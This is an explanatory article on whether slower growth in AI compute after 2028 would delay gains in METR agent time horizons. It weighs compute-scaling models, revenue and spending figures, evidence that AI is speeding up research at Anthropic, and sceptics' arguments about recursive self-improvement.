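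Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of chips triples in a year, from one unit to three, meaning the industry installs two units. If spending stays flat while chips improve by 30% a year, the industry installs 2.6 units the next year. The stock grows 1.9-fold that year, then 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold in the following two years. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, though it considers the current pace unsustainable unless the economy changes dramatically.

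### Who pays?

Investment in AI chips and data centers was heading toward $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

Once the top labs use most of the world's chips, their compute can quadruple each year only if the world's total compute does too. With chips improving by 30% a year, spending would have to triple annually (4/1.3 is about 3.1). Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy.

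Customers could pay for some of it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's growth has slowed since. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), which draws on a securities filing, reports that revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the second.

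Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing. But the company reported an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so it needs rapid growth to continue for years.

Investors have been willing to bet on that. Anthropic's stock-market offering on November 19 came to about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But the company's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter. If that bill grows fourfold in a year, even the largest public offering on record would cover only about six months of it in late 2027.

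### From compute to time horizons

Slower growth in compute could slow the progress of agents. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive that the logarithm of METR's time horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too.

They start from the assumption that the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

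Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*. Efficiency improves each year at the rate

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Here *k* is a constant, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If compute for experiments (*E*) grows at a steady rate, efficiency (*A*) eventually does too. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, so β × (growth rate of *A*) = λ × (growth rate of *E*). Efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as compute for experiments.

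Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when *A* × *C* rises by 1%. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model, γ was therefore also constant, so the two growth rates are proportional.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. Multiplying 0.454 by (1 + 0.95) gives 0.885, and the table shows the resulting horizons.

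| Compute grows each year | Time horizon grows each year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.4 times | 7 months |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 23 months |

The top row matches the historical trend of doubling about every seven months. The doubling time in the third row is twice as long because growth of two times a year is half as fast as four times a year on a logarithmic scale, taking two years to produce a fourfold increase instead of one. The bottom row corresponds to the third year of flat spending in the earlier example.

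### The forecasts

To forecast the horizon, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate as from 2018 to 2025, and that after 2030 compute would grow as fast as in the last year of the projections. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

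If the old trend had continued, agents would have completed one-month tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, they reach that success rate in 2033. The slowdown delays an 80% success rate on these tasks by seven years.

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2029, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and a milestone that was four years away is delayed by four. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon at any given time, so when the slowdown begins it has further to go to reach the same length, and its delay is longer.

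Small changes in the model can make the delays much longer. In the main forecast, agents reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks two years later. The delay is seven years if each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last. Whitfill and colleagues call the OpenAI scenario primarily illustrative, and the exact dates deserve little confidence because they vary so much between versions of the model.

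### Where the model could be wrong

Some of the assumptions are easy to defend. For example, small differences between the growth rates of training compute and experiment compute barely change the result. The assumption that γ is constant is harder to defend. To test it, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes. On a logarithmic scale, straight lines with one shared slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within each group of results, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

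However, the lines flatten at the top. The larger Llama models trained on the same text as the smaller ones, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%, but a curve with diminishing returns fits better, at 97%. The test also covers only two model families, and most of the horizons come from benchmark scores instead of METR's own tests. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

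Both families date from 2024, before developers used RL on task success at large scale, so the test shows little about how much a unit of RL compute adds to the horizon. The model also doesn't distinguish RL from pretraining. If part of the horizon growth in 2024 and 2025 came from a one-time increase in RL's share of compute, the historical ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is too high to extrapolate, and progress would be slower than forecast once that increase ends.

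Recent evidence points against a slowdown. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the trend behind the forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) after 3.8 more doublings, around April 2027, which is two years before even the no-slowdown forecast. If the February horizon was 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's interval, it would reach a month around August 2027.

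OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year before this acceleration and was on course to do so again in 2026, so either each unit of compute now contributes more to the horizon or something other than compute is contributing. If the horizon's growth is still proportional to compute growth, but at a higher ratio, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, which is the old trend. Progress would then fall short of extrapolations from 2026, but agents would keep improving quickly.

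Another problem with the forecasts at 80% reliability is that they depend on the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, an online discussion of METR's latest results, reports that these horizons have begun to diverge after moving together for years.

### Adding researchers to the equation

The model's most important assumption is that only compute limits the discovery of better algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the model accurate only until such a process begins.

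Another version of the model makes discoveries depend on both compute and human labor, with a weight of 0.67 on labor. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute here slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so including human labor in the model hardly changes the forecast.

Adding AI researchers changes it a great deal. The same formula gives these results if effective research labor, meaning human work plus whatever AI adds to it, grows tenfold a year:

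| Compute grows each year | Research labor grows each year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 9 months |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 15 months |
| 2 times | 10 times | 8 months |

In the last row, automated research makes up for the whole slowdown in compute, but only if labor keeps growing tenfold every year. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then stops improving, progress speeds up for a while but later slows again, because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

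The result also depends on whether labor can replace experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that it can't. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which it can:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Under this formula, if compute for research is half of what it would otherwise have been, the same progress takes 1.8 times as much labor. If compute doubles annually instead of quadrupling, after two years it is a quarter of what it would have been, and the same progress takes 3.1 times as much labor. Both increases are well below the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. However, the extra labor replaces only compute for research, so the final training run would still be smaller.

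### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's November estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the reason, and that it found no compute or data bottleneck holding progress back.

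*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. At 1.1-fold, there would be very little acceleration to explain. One possible reason for the lower figures is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make its recent improvement look too large.

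Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic increased compute in proportion to labor, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In his formula, a tenfold increase in labor speeds up research 3.5-fold if compute is unchanged and tenfold if compute also increases tenfold.

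METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from the compute used for experiments. Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year during the period METR examined. The assessment therefore shows what automated research can do when new chips are plentiful. The absence of bottlenecks in 2026 is weak evidence about the years after 2028 if chips are scarcer then.

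METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before the model's release. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

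### The sceptics

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, doubts that more code means proportionally more progress. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, September 2026), he said that a model may write far more code than a person without making that person a hundred times as productive. Work then piles up wherever the model is weak, such as in judgment or checking its own results. He also said that each new model amazes people for about a month before its faults start to show, and thought that this cycle might repeat more often than people expect.

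Two other researchers suggested different obstacles. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which agents excel at everything developers turn into a benchmark or training environment, but a gap between training and the real world persists. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten wondered how far the current combination of transformers (the standard design of language models) and RL is from the best possible method. If it is far from the best, a million automated researchers might keep refining a method with little room left for improvement.

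Patel had asked them to suppose that AI had not transformed the world by 2036 and to give the most likely technical reason, so their answers are not forecasts. Millidge called his own scenario unlikely because RL in practice already produces some of the generalization that would be missing in that scenario.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose each improvement produces a further improvement a fifth as large. One unit of progress then becomes 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 units. If each further improvement is only a tenth as large, the total is 1.11. Either would be a useful boost to research, but far too small to replace a large part of the growth in compute.

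Naam's case also rests partly on seeing no signs of acceleration. He published it in September 2026, six weeks before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. METR's evidence included Anthropic's unreleased models, which show the change most clearly. The rest of his argument could hold even if progress is speeding up, because ideas can still get harder to find and a constant pace can still require ever more resources. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

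### Which comes first?

Automated research would help most if it arrived while compute was still growing quickly, and several forecasts expect it to. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On either schedule, the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues expect after 2028 would come too late to prevent research from being automated.

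Extrapolations like these assume that agents will learn to do the last, hardest-to-check parts of research as quickly as they learned the earlier ones, and Schulman's point about bottlenecks is a reason to doubt that. But forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

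If full automation takes until the 2030s, labs will have to reach it with slower growth in compute. The slowdown would probably affect training on long agent tasks first, because they need the most compute per rollout. Researchers, human or automated, could find methods that learn more from each rollout, but testing those methods would also take compute.
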